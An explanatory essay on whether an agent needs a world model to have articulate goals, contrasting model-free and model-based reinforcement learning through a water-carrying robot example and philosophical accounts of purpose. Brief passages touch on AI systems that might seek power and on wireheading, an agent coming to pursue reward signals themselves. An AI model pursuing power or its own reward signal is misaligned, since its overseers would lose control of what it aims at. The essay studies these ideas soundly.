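# Whether an agent needs a model of its environment to have articulate goals, and what counts as knowing a goal

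## What do "goal", "model" and "articulate" mean here?

In the widest sense, a goal is an outcome that an activity aims at. A traveller planning a journey has a goal, but biologists also attribute goals to activities that nobody plans. For example, the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent by compensating for what a person drinks or sweats out. Both reach their outcomes fairly reliably, but only the traveller can work out beforehand where each route leads and what it will cost. Researchers in cybernetics, psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence have all had to decide how much this difference matters, and they share no vocabulary for it.

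"Goal-directed", for example, means different things to different researchers. *Goal Attributions in Biology*, by the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), describes a mid-twentieth-century debate in which the regulation of water in the blood was a textbook case of goal-directedness. Researchers who study animal behaviour use the term for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal, which excludes the blood example. The term is no more settled in AI research. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects only how well some formal model fits the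 system. That may be too pessimistic, but it is a good reason to define the terms first.

### A robot with a glass of water

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, and whose actions affect what it observes next. For example, a robot might carry a glass of water to a desk through one of two corridors. Corridor A takes three steps, and the robot knocks over a vase on the second. Corridor B takes five steps, and the robot damages nothing.

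The robot's policy is the rule, learned or built in, that maps its observations (and its goal, if someone gives it one) to actions. "At the fork, take corridor A" is a policy. Tossing a coin at the fork is also a policy, since a policy may assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, and reinforcement learning is training that adjusts the agent's policy so that it collects more reward. This robot receives 1 when it delivers the water and 0 at every other step. The vase does not affect the reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward on step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Corridor A is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81, and corridor B is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

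Those two figures are action values. The action value of a choice is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it makes that choice and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + 0.9 R₂ + 0.9² R₃ + …

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action, and Rₙ is the reward on the nth step from there. For the robot, every term but one is zero.

Giving an agent a reward does not determine whether it represents a goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning models commonly treat highly rewarding states as end goals, and states expected to lead to a lot of reward later as subgoals. This is a convenient way to specify a task, but an agent could reach the desk a thousand times without containing anything that stands for a desk with water on it.

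Now suppose engineers build the robot in two versions. The value robot stores 0.81 for corridor A, 0.66 for corridor B, and nothing else. It can get these numbers by making trips down each corridor and averaging the discounted reward. At the fork it takes the corridor with the larger number, and after that the only way is forward. The stored numbers don't record how long a corridor is or how large its reward is. A five-step corridor with a reward of about 1.23 at the end would also come out at 0.81.

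The prediction robot stores what each step leads to:

| Where the robot is | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | Enter corridor A | First stretch of A, vase standing |
| First stretch of A | Go forward | Second stretch of A, vase broken |
| Second stretch of A | Go forward | At the desk, water delivered, vase broken |
| At the fork | Enter corridor B | First stretch of B, vase standing |
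| First, second or third stretch of B | Go forward | Next stretch of B, vase standing |
| Fourth stretch of B | Go forward | At the desk, water delivered, vase standing |

It also has the rule that a delivery earns 1. At the fork, it follows each chain of entries to the desk and counts three steps one way and five the other. Discounting gives values of 0.81 and 0.66, so it takes corridor A, as its twin does.

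The value robot is a model-free agent. Training gives it stored action values or a policy to act from, and its design includes no separate predictor of outcomes. The prediction robot is a model-based agent, one that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and evaluating the predictions. As long as nothing in the building changes, an onlooker cannot tell the robots apart, because both deliver the water and break the vase.

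### Three things called a model

Calling an agent "model-free" doesn't settle what it contains, partly because "model" has at least three meanings in this literature. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. More than a year later, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term loosely defined.

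In the weakest sense, a model is anything inside a system that correlates with something outside it. For example, the weight of a robot vacuum cleaner's dust bin correlates with how dirty the floor was. Such correlations are very easy to find, and Li and colleagues explain why a definition that requires little more is empty. If any function may be used to translate a network's internal activity into a state of the world, one can pick a function, call its output the model, and find a "model" in every network. They therefore allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. They also ask whether an equally simple function could extract the same information from the raw input. If it could, the network has not learned the model, because the data already contained it.

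A state representation is information about how things are now, which need not include how they would change. Li and colleagues, too, use a vacuum cleaner as an example. Its network turns camera images into motor commands, and somewhere in between it represents the machine's position on a floor plan. Another of their examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network turned out to track the writer's sentiment, but it carries no information about what would improve the writer's mood.

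From here on, a "world model" means information in the agent that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. The vacuum cleaner's world model would include the fact that driving forward from the square by the stairs ends at the bottom of the stairs. Formally, a world model is an estimate of p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the state, which describes the current environment, from the dynamics, which govern how that state evolves, often under the influence of actions.

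The sources use the term "world model" differently. Li and colleagues use it for what is only a state representation in the vocabulary above, since they deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. Zhu uses it for anything learned that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics, which includes both state representations and models of the effects of actions. Zhu also distinguishes passive prediction from prediction that takes an action as an input. This distinction matters for choice because a network trained on video may continue a scene convincingly without holding any information about how the scene would have gone if someone had turned left.

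"Model-free" and "model-based" refer to world models, and they describe what designers put into an agent, not what training may have produced. Li and colleagues mention reports of map-like representations in navigation agents whose training was model-free. Such a map is a state representation. We can't tell from the label "model-free" whether these agents also learn to predict the results of their actions.

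### Pursued goals and articulate goals

A pursued goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not anything in the system represents it. Some philosophers use plain "goal" in much this way. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants understand actions, treats a goal as an outcome to which an action is directed, not as a mental representation. In its example, an adult swings a small child around, which makes her laugh and breaks a vase. The adult explains that only the laughter was the goal.

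The robot can offer no such explanation, and it breaks the vase as reliably as it delivers the water. "Tends to bring about" therefore has to mean more than "regularly causes" if the delivery is a pursued goal and the breakage is not. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account Okasha sets out, looked for two marks: plasticity, meaning that the system can reach the outcome from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence, meaning that it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. Training on the robot's reward has this kind of bias toward the delivery. If someone moves the desk, further training will bring the robot to the desk's new place, but if someone moves the vase, nothing in the reward will lead the robot to follow it.

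Even with these marks, the boundary is not sharp. Okasha discusses plankton that rise and sink over the day in response to light. Constant light looks like the goal of the movement, but evolution probably favoured it for a benefit that goes along with the light level, such as safety from predators. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related difficulty about a mouse in a maze. In an ordinary maze, the same run is consistent with the mouse wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

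Pursuit of a goal comes in degrees, and a weak tendency can be a borderline case. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grid worlds to a goal square. In one version they left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs. It also picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. On that evidence, it would be a stretch, but not absurd, to say that the model pursued the key as a goal.

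"Articulate goal" is not a standard technical term. Here it means a goal that the agent represents as an outcome, linked to its means and consequences, so that the agent can compare it with other goals, revise it and use it in new circumstances. The nearest established notion is the psychologists' sense of "goal-directed", which covers behaviour controlled by knowledge of the value of goals and of how actions relate to their consequences. In AI safety, the forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes a related notion, which involves looking inside a system for an explicit representation of the goal and an explicit process that optimises for it. An articulate goal also needs the links to consequences. A stored picture of the finished job, with no information about how to get there or what would come of it, is a represented goal but not an articulate one.

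"Articulate" here means "jointed", or having distinct parts that connect. An animal without language could have a goal with that structure. Being able to state a goal is not sufficient to make it articulate, because a machine could print a fluent sentence about its goal while the sentence played no part in selecting its actions.

Distinguishing pursued goals from articulate ones also softens an old disagreement. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether being goal-directed is the same as being model-based. It uses an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play noughts and crosses with identical moves, but one searches ahead through the rules and the other reads its moves from a giant lookup table. One commenter objects that strong model-free game players, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, seem goal-directed too. The objection is surely right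 about pursued goals, since even the lookup table wins games. But a system's win rate doesn't show whether anything in it amounts to an articulate goal.

### Knowing how, and knowing what else

An agent can have two kinds of knowledge about a goal. Implementation knowledge is knowing how to bring the goal about. Side-effect knowledge is knowing what else will happen if the agent brings it about in a given way. Side effects depend on the method, so the broken vase results from delivering water through corridor A, not from delivering water in general.

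The value robot has a thin sort of implementation knowledge, because it gets the water to the desk every time. Philosophers would argue over whether this counts as knowledge. The robot has no side-effect knowledge, since the numbers 0.81 and 0.66 contain no information about a vase. The prediction robot has both kinds, but its side-effect knowledge comes from one column of its table, and the engineers could have left the vase out of that column. The robot would then still have had a world model and planned the same route, but with no information about the damage.

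Side-effect knowledge also does not make an agent careful. The prediction robot's table lists the broken vase as an outcome, but the robot still takes corridor A because the reward gives the vase no weight.

The definition of an articulate goal suggests that an agent needs a world model to have one, since linking a goal to its consequences requires some information about them. The dispute is over how much information the agent needs, what form it must take, and whether the agent could compare and revise its goals without it. Another question is whether an agent knows a goal if it can reach it, or must also know what else will change when it does.

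## Can a system pursue a goal without a model of its surroundings?

A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without any information about what its heater does. It subtracts the measured temperature from the set temperature to get an error. At 17 degrees the error is 3, so the thermostat turns the heater on until the error reaches zero. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the error returns and the heater starts again. If an electrician wired the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would chill a cold room indefinitely.

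Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback. The effect of the output returns as input and reduces the error that triggered the output. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, bases a general account of purpose on negative feedback. It defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any particular final condition.

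Rosenblueth and colleagues classed behaviour as purposeful whether or not it involved prediction, and treated predictive behaviour as a special class. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus without extrapolating where a moving source will go next, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. They also ranked predictions by order. The cat's is first-order because it foresees only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Only the thrower clearly needs a world model, because the stone's path depends on the throw, while the cat could manage by forecasting the mouse's path.

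The feedback account also explains one way that goal-directed behavior can fail. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, corrects again, and swings wider each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

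### Weighted wheels and missing pins

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the cyberneticians' definition of purpose was far too broad. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that even a static object "behaves" in their sense if the things around it move. Nahas (2025) recounts two more of Taylor's examples in *Organisms as Agents*. Under the definition, a roulette wheel with a weight in it has a purpose because it reliably comes to rest in one position. So does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, because it has reached a final condition that correlates with an event.

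In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's example by accepting, according to Nahas, that some purposeful behaviour is passive, such as that of a compass or a weighted roulette wheel. They had little choice, because they also insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act itself, without any study of the object's structure. Ernest Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence don't help much to distinguish the wheel from a torpedo, since a weighted wheel settles in the same place from almost any spin and returns there after a nudge. The torpedo differs because it has one part that registers the error and another that acts on it, but one has to look inside to see this.

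The feedback account also has difficulty with goals whose objects don't exist. Nahas takes from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry the case of someone hunting for a pin where there are none. The hunt has a goal, but no signal can come from a pin that isn't there. A thermostat avoids the problem because someone has set its dial, so the target is inside the device. The account works best for goals like the thermostat's, where a single quantity has to stay close to a given value.

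### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks showed that robots could also produce much richer behaviour without a central model. Traditional robots kept an internal inventory of the objects around them, tracked each one over time, and used this inventory to plan. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks proposed building robots from independent activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection from perception to action. One activity might turn the wheels away from anything nearby while another drives towards open space. The two need very little communication because each responds to the situation the other has helped produce. Robots built this way ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

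Brooks recommended using the world as its own model. A robot that keeps taking fresh sensor readings has less need for a stored map of an office, which goes out of date when somebody moves a chair. Critics took him to be rejecting internal representation altogether, but in a later reply, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020), he called that criticism invalid. He allowed partial models of the world but rejected any explicit representation of goals inside the machine. His robots are therefore good evidence that a system can pursue goals without having articulate ones, and weaker evidence that it can do so without any model.

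An agent can rely on sensing the world instead of modelling it only up to a point. A robot's sensors can detect where a vase is now, but not where it will be after the robot's next step. If the robot has to take the step to find out, it may knock the vase over before it can sense the result.

### How credit travels back along a chain

Neither the thermostat nor a robot with fixed activities has learned for itself what works, and Perry thought this mattered a great deal. As Nahas explains his view, a thermostat's adjustments merely complement changes in the room, and saying that they happen for the sake of the result adds nothing. Means and ends arise with learning, when an animal tries one action after another and keeps one because it suited the end.

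Q-learning, a model-free method that dates from 1989, does something like this with numbers. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step it computes an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is the discount. The agent raises Q(s, a) if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative. The method belongs to a family called temporal-difference learning, which Haas explains with a weather forecast in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. Suppose that on Monday you put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60 per cent. You can correct Monday's forecast towards Tuesday's at once, without waiting until Saturday.

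Suppose the water-carrying robot learns corridor A in this way. The reward is 1 on reaching the desk, the discount is 0.9, and the estimates for the corridor start at zero. At the fork there is now also a side door, which gives a reward of 0.3 immediately and ends the trip. The robot has tried the door and stored 0.3 for it. To keep the arithmetic short, let the robot correct each estimate by the whole error. (In practice it would use a fraction, because outcomes vary.)

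| Trips down corridor A | Fork: enter A | First stretch: go forward | Second stretch: go forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trip, the first two steps bring no reward and lead to states where every estimate is zero, so their errors are zero. The last step has an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. On the second trip, going forward from the first stretch again brings no reward but leads to a state with an estimate of 1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the third trip, the error at the fork is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. Until then, the side door has the highest estimate at the fork and the robot enters corridor A only when it explores, but afterwards it prefers the corridor.

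The robot now passes up an immediate reward to take a step that earns nothing. Haas gives the human example of grinding coffee beans, which is not rewarding but has a high expected value as a step on the way to coffee. The robot treats entering the corridor as a means in the same sense, but it can't predict what the step will lead to. Each update used the next state, because the robot had to be there to look up the estimate, but the robot kept only the resulting number. Like the value robot's numbers, the stored values are forecasts of reward only.

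The method also works beyond short chains. When the estimates are stored in a table, they converge on the correct values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its corrections suitably. In 2015, DQN, which replaced the table with a deep neural network, reached human-level performance on Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it had to learn each game separately. But DQN is weaker evidence that a system can pursue a goal without a model than the small table above, where we can read every entry and see that there is no model. DQN's network may have formed one in training, and some theorists have offered proofs that sufficiently capable agents must contain one.

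### Indicators, classifiers and goals

Credit assignment explains why the robot enters the corridor. Fred Dretske's theory of action offers one way to approach the philosophical question of whether this makes the delivery the robot's goal. For Dretske, action is behaviour governed by thought, but the thought can be very simple. He set three conditions: an internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

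A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. When it sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a particular state. If the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, learning connects that state to pecking, and the connection forms because the state correlates with red pellets. The state has become an indicator, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it. The theory does not require the bird to predict what will happen when it pecks.

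Dretske's learning requirement is meant to keep the class of agents small. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold, and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have one that correlates with the season. The requirement excludes both because a manufacturer connected the thermostat's state to its effects and evolution connected the plant's. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives only a partial answer, that agents need some independence from the information that went into making them. He then accepts the requirement for the sake of argument and criticises other parts of Dretske's account.

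Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training it receives an image, outputs a probability for each category, receives the correct label and adjusts its connections. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pandas, and comes to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets those conditions. But its outputs don't affect which image comes next. It has a function, as a heart does, but Butlin doesn't think it pursues a goal.

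He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It has to draw on information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it has to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. A system that has learned its behaviour in this way is an agent and has goals. The amendment gives these results:

| System | Does it have goals? | Reason |
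|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Its outputs don't affect its inputs |
| Q-learner | Yes | Credit passes back through sequences of actions |
| Monte Carlo learner, which averages the total reward that followed each action | Yes | The averages depend on where actions led |
| Learner that builds a model and searches ahead | Yes | It chooses actions for their later rewards |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | No | It doesn't learn |
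| Bandit learner, which finds the best-paying of several levers | No | Pulling a lever doesn't change its situation |
| Network trained on correct answers to copy a Q-learner | No | Its training ignores the effects of its outputs |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | In training, its outputs don't affect its inputs |

On this account, a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for having goals. If engineers wrote the prediction robot's table of outcomes, it has no goals, however well it plans. The value robot, a Monte Carlo learner that averaged its rewards over many trips, does have goals, but only barely, because it has a single choice to make and its problem is hardly different from picking the better of two levers.

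It is harder to accept that a perfect copy of a Q-learner would do everything the original does, yet only the original would have goals. Butlin accepts this because he thinks that whether something is an agent depends on its history. He also argues that looking only at how a system reasons when it acts would fail to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that point. That is a fair reply if the aim is to explain how the behaviour arose, but a difference in history that doesn't affect behaviour isn't much use for predicting what the system will do next.

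Butlin defends the view that a system can have goals without a model, but he limits his claim. He says his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's action to be goal-directed rather than habitual, a distinction psychologists test by experiment. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), he argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that those that search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

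### Intention without foresight

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes the bolder claim that a lack of planning doesn't rule out intention in a machine. It compares model-free agents with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and intuitive side of human thinking. A trained model-free agent recognises a situation and looks up what to do, much as a driver brakes at a red light. Philosophers of action commonly accept that people do such things intentionally without deliberating first, and the paper extends this reasoning to machines.

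Two problems weaken the comparison. Psychologists dispute the division into two systems, as Ashton and Franklin warn. More seriously, Markus Schlosser, the philosopher they rely on most, holds that an intentional action needs a conscious intention, either at the time or earlier. The driver meets that condition because she once learned what red lights are for and could say so now, but a Q-learner has no earlier conscious intention.

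Ashton and Franklin also try definitions from criminal law. Under one, a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward function might stand in for the wanting, and training makes an action more likely if it has led to the outcome before. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far. They prefer a test of disappointment, under which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the agent regard the action as a failure.

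Q-learning gives that test a precise form, since a disappointment is a negative error. If the trained robot reaches the desk and receives no reward, the error on the last step is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If someone has taken the vase away beforehand, the errors stay at zero. The test therefore separates delivering the water from breaking the vase, as it should. But the errors also stay at zero if a faulty sensor issues the reward when the glass is empty. On this test, the robot "intends" the reward, and the water matters only as long as it comes with the reward.

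Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free agent can't predict what its actions will change or explain why it chose them, and that it would be hard to get it to follow an instruction such as "do not lie". To find out what it intends, someone else has to use the environment in which it learned to work out which outcomes were means and which were side effects. They suggest that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with that environment. This is close to Brooks's view of intelligence, but it places much of what makes the behaviour intentional outside the agent.

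### Can reward stand for any goal?

Suppose a model-free agent aims at reward. The case for model-free goals would then be stronger if having a goal were just a matter of aiming at reward. The reward hypothesis is close to this view. In the textbook wording that Haas quotes, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as the maximization of expected value" of a cumulative sum of reward.

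*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers too readily assume that a reward function can express any goal. It draws on a 2023 analysis by Bowling and colleagues, who treat a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. They show that a reward function can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms: the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about timing.

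Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. The completeness axiom requires that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. Abel and colleagues point out that people may have no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast, or happiness with justice. Preferences about risk can violate the independence axiom. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No assignment of values to $0, $1 million and $5 million makes both choices maximise expected value. This is the Allais paradox, and a designer who wanted a machine to share that kind of caution could not express it as an ordinary sum of rewards.

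Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what the axioms exclude and staying open to other ways of specifying goals, such as constraints or logical formulas, without giving up rewards. That seems right, and plenty of goals do fit the axioms, such as delivering a glass of water. But even for those goals, the hypothesis is about what a designer can express, and the robot that learns from the reward needn't represent any of what the designer expressed.

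## Why might anticipating consequences make a goal articulate?

The value robot delivers water reliably, but it contains only two numbers. People usually do more with their goals than that. A traveller who hears that her hotel has closed cancels the trip, and if she hears that the road has flooded she takes another road. She can do both from her armchair, because she has already worked out where each journey would lead. The central argument generalises from cases like hers:

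1. An agent has an articulate goal only if it can treat the goal as an outcome distinct from the acts that produce it.
2. An agent can treat an outcome in this way only if it links acts to outcomes before it acts.
3. Links of this kind are a world model.
4. Therefore, an agent has an articulate goal only if it has a world model.

Premise 1 mostly spells out the definition of "articulate". "Goal" can also be used in a less demanding sense, as when Butlin attributes goals to systems that learn from the later effects of their outputs. But the premise also reflects a distinction that philosophers have independent reasons to draw. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when an internal state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. A motor neuron firing in the spinal cord makes a muscle more likely to contract, but Ward classes the firing as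 a mere trigger because it reliably causes one specific behaviour. A state that represents an outcome must be able to help bring it about through different behaviours. The value robot's 0.81 is a trigger by that test, because its only possible effect is to favour entering corridor A.

Premise 3 is close to true by the definition of a world model. The model's links between actions and consequences can be coarse. A robot that stored only "corridor A: water delivered, vase broken" would still have a small world model, even though it left out the steps in between. The links can also be wrong. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may miss its goal square and still act sensibly given its mistaken beliefs about the grid.

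The argument therefore depends on premise 2, and a thermostat is a possible counterexample. Its target is set by a dial that is separate from the heater. If someone turns the dial to 18, the thermostat immediately starts regulating to the new target, heating more or less as the weather requires. In one sense, it keeps its outcome separate from its acts without linking the two in advance. If premise 1 requires only this kind of separation, premise 2 is false.

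A defender of the argument must also require the agent to treat the outcome as something its acts lead to, so that it can work out whether a given act would achieve the outcome and what the agent would give up. This makes premise 2 hard to deny, but it turns premise 1 into a demanding claim about which goals should be called articulate. The best reason to accept the demanding version is that meeting this requirement affects what an agent can do when something changes.

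### Three changes to the robot's task

Suppose the value robot has made 100 trips down corridor A and weights them equally in its average. Both robots still prefer corridor A, at 0.81, to corridor B, at 0.66.

Suppose people stop wanting the water and the engineers set the reward for a delivery to 0. This changes one rule in the prediction robot. The robot still follows each chain of entries to a delivery at the desk, but it now values both routes at 0. The value robot still has its old numbers and sets off down corridor A. After *n* unrewarded trips, its average for A is 81/(100 + *n*), which doesn't fall below B's 0.656 until the 24th trip. It then switches to corridor B and keeps delivering water.

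The engineers could set both of the value robot's numbers to 0 by hand, but this works only because they know that all of the value came from the water. If part of the 0.81 had come from passing a charging point, they would have had to work out which part, using knowledge of the link between act and outcome that they have and the robot lacks.

Now suppose that people want water again, but a cabinet blocks the second stretch of corridor A, and someone tells both robots. The prediction robot needs to change one row of its table: going forward from the first stretch now leaves it where it was. No chain through A reaches the desk, so A is worth 0 and the robot takes B without having tried A. The value robot has nowhere to put the news, because neither of its numbers is about the second stretch. It has to go in and fail. (If nobody had told the prediction robot, it would have gone in too, but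 a single failure would be enough to correct the row.)

Finally, with the cabinet gone, the owners set a penalty of 0.5 for breaking a vase. The vase breaks on the second step, so the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The prediction robot recomputes the value of A as 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 and takes B. Any penalty above about 0.17 would have had the same effect. The value robot, averaging as before, breaks 52 more vases before it changes corridor. A learner that gave more weight to recent trips would switch sooner, but only after breaking at least one vase under the new penalty.

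| Change | Value robot, before any new trip | Prediction robot, before any new trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.81, B 0.66: takes A | A 0.81, B 0.66: takes A |
| Nobody wants the water | A 0.81, B 0.66: takes A | A 0, B 0: no reason to take either |
| A cabinet blocks A | A 0.81, B 0.66: takes A | A 0, B 0.66: takes B |
| A broken vase costs 0.5 | A 0.81, B 0.66: takes A | A 0.36, B 0.66: takes B |

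These calculations illustrate premise 2 but don't prove it, partly because the value robot can observe only that it has reached the fork. If engineers gave it a camera and trained it in buildings where cabinets sometimes block corridor A, it could store a separate value for "at the fork, A blocked" and switch corridors as soon as it saw the blockage. Stored values can handle any change that the training covered, so prediction helps when the change is new. This is why psychologists who test animals for goal-directed behaviour make an outcome unattractive only after training ends.

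### Is goal-directed the same as model-based?

Contributors to AI safety forums have argued about how much of this the definition of a goal should include. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi starts from the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which he found in a reinforcement learning textbook. He tentatively links it to Rohin Shah's suggestion that we can predict what a goal-directed agent will do in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves its goal. The water robots fit both ideas. Someone who knew only that the prediction robot was trying to make a delivery, and what the owners thought of the vase, could have predicted its response to all three changes, but would have been wrong about the value robot every time.

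The commenter who cited AlphaStar and OpenAI Five against this idea adds that model-free methods usually match model-based ones in the end, though they often need more experience. The commenter also sees a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness instead of a line. The commenter's other example is harder to deal with. An agent can escape any simply connected maze (one without detached walls) by keeping its right hand on the wall. If someone writes this rule directly into the agent, it is hard to find a model in it.

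The wall-follower shows that an agent can be flexible about means without anticipating consequences. On its first attempt, it gets out of a maze it has never seen, using a sequence of turns that nobody stored. But it would fail the other two tests. It would still head for the exit if the exit stopped being worth reaching, and it couldn't take into account that one passage had become harder to walk through. That seems the right result, because although it pursues the exit very well, nothing in it relates the exit to anything else.

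In 2020, the safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished the objectives for which designers or evolution select a system from the goals that the system itself has. He thought AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were probably competent at the objectives they were selected for without understanding them. He tied an agent's own goals to six abilities, each a matter of degree. The agent understands that it is part of the world and affects it, considers many possible plans, ranks them by their outcomes, takes account of distant and long-term effects, acts as a unit to carry out the chosen plan, and adapts the plan as things change. A satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic, for example, can rank plans by outcomes to a small degree but has little of the other abilities.

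Ngo was asking which AI systems might seek power, so his list includes abilities that an articulate goal doesn't need. A robot can have an articulate goal about one glass of water without considering distant effects. But premise 2 does require the abilities to plan and to rank plans by outcomes, and Ngo didn't think a system would lack them just because it was called "model-free". He predicted that a generally intelligent system trained without a model would end up planning with an implicit one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since reported a small example, a box-pushing agent that appears to search forward through possible plans. So the game players are a weak counterexample to the argument, because they may have learned to predict.

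Oliver Sourbut starts from the decision procedure instead. He says a system deliberates if it generates candidate proposals, promotes some and demotes others, and turns the result into action. A reaction is the limiting case with only one candidate, so a thermostat is a repeated reaction. This distinction differs from the one between the two robots. The value robot deliberates, because it weighs two candidates at 0.81 and 0.66 and acts on the larger, whereas a robot with only the rule "take corridor A" would be reacting. Comparing options is therefore not enough for premise 2. That premise also depends on where the weights come from, and the value robot's come from totals of past reward, with no record of what earned them.

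### Desires inside a model

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes in more detail what a model adds. Its agent learns to predict the world, itself and its future rewards, and then takes the actions it predicts will turn out best. Because the agent can't look up the reward function, it can learn only by experience that it hates stubbing its toe. It can then move the chair to avoid doing it again. Byrnes imagines this system as an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. Whenever the reward is higher or lower than the agent's desire for what just happened, the demon adjusts the desire, guessing which part of the agent's world model was responsible.

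The agent's desires therefore attach to things in its world model, so it can want only what it can conceive of. This design puts premise 1 into practice, and it also separates the agent's goal from its reward. For example, a child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Later she may learn that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but because candy already predicts it, there is no prediction error to correct and she doesn't come to want the signals. Byrnes argues that an agent built like this would usually be trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise its reward.

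A model can make a goal articulate without making it the intended goal, or even a consistent one. The prediction robot's engineers wrote the rule that a delivery earns 1. If the robot had to learn what was rewarding, it might credit the reward to water on the desk, to any glass on the desk, or to being near the desk. It could then compare routes, avoid cabinets and leave vases intact while pursuing the wrong outcome. Byrnes also expects the demon's edits to leave desires somewhat inconsistent, so that a plan looks attractive when the agent thinks about it in one way and unattractive in another.

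### Policies that take the goal as an input

An engineer might object that the robot could get the same flexibility more simply, without any built-in prediction. A policy could be trained to choose actions based on a goal as well as the situation, π(a | s, g), where g might be "water at the desk" or "water at the printer". Changing g would immediately change the behaviour. The goal would be separate from the acts, and the agent could use it in many situations.

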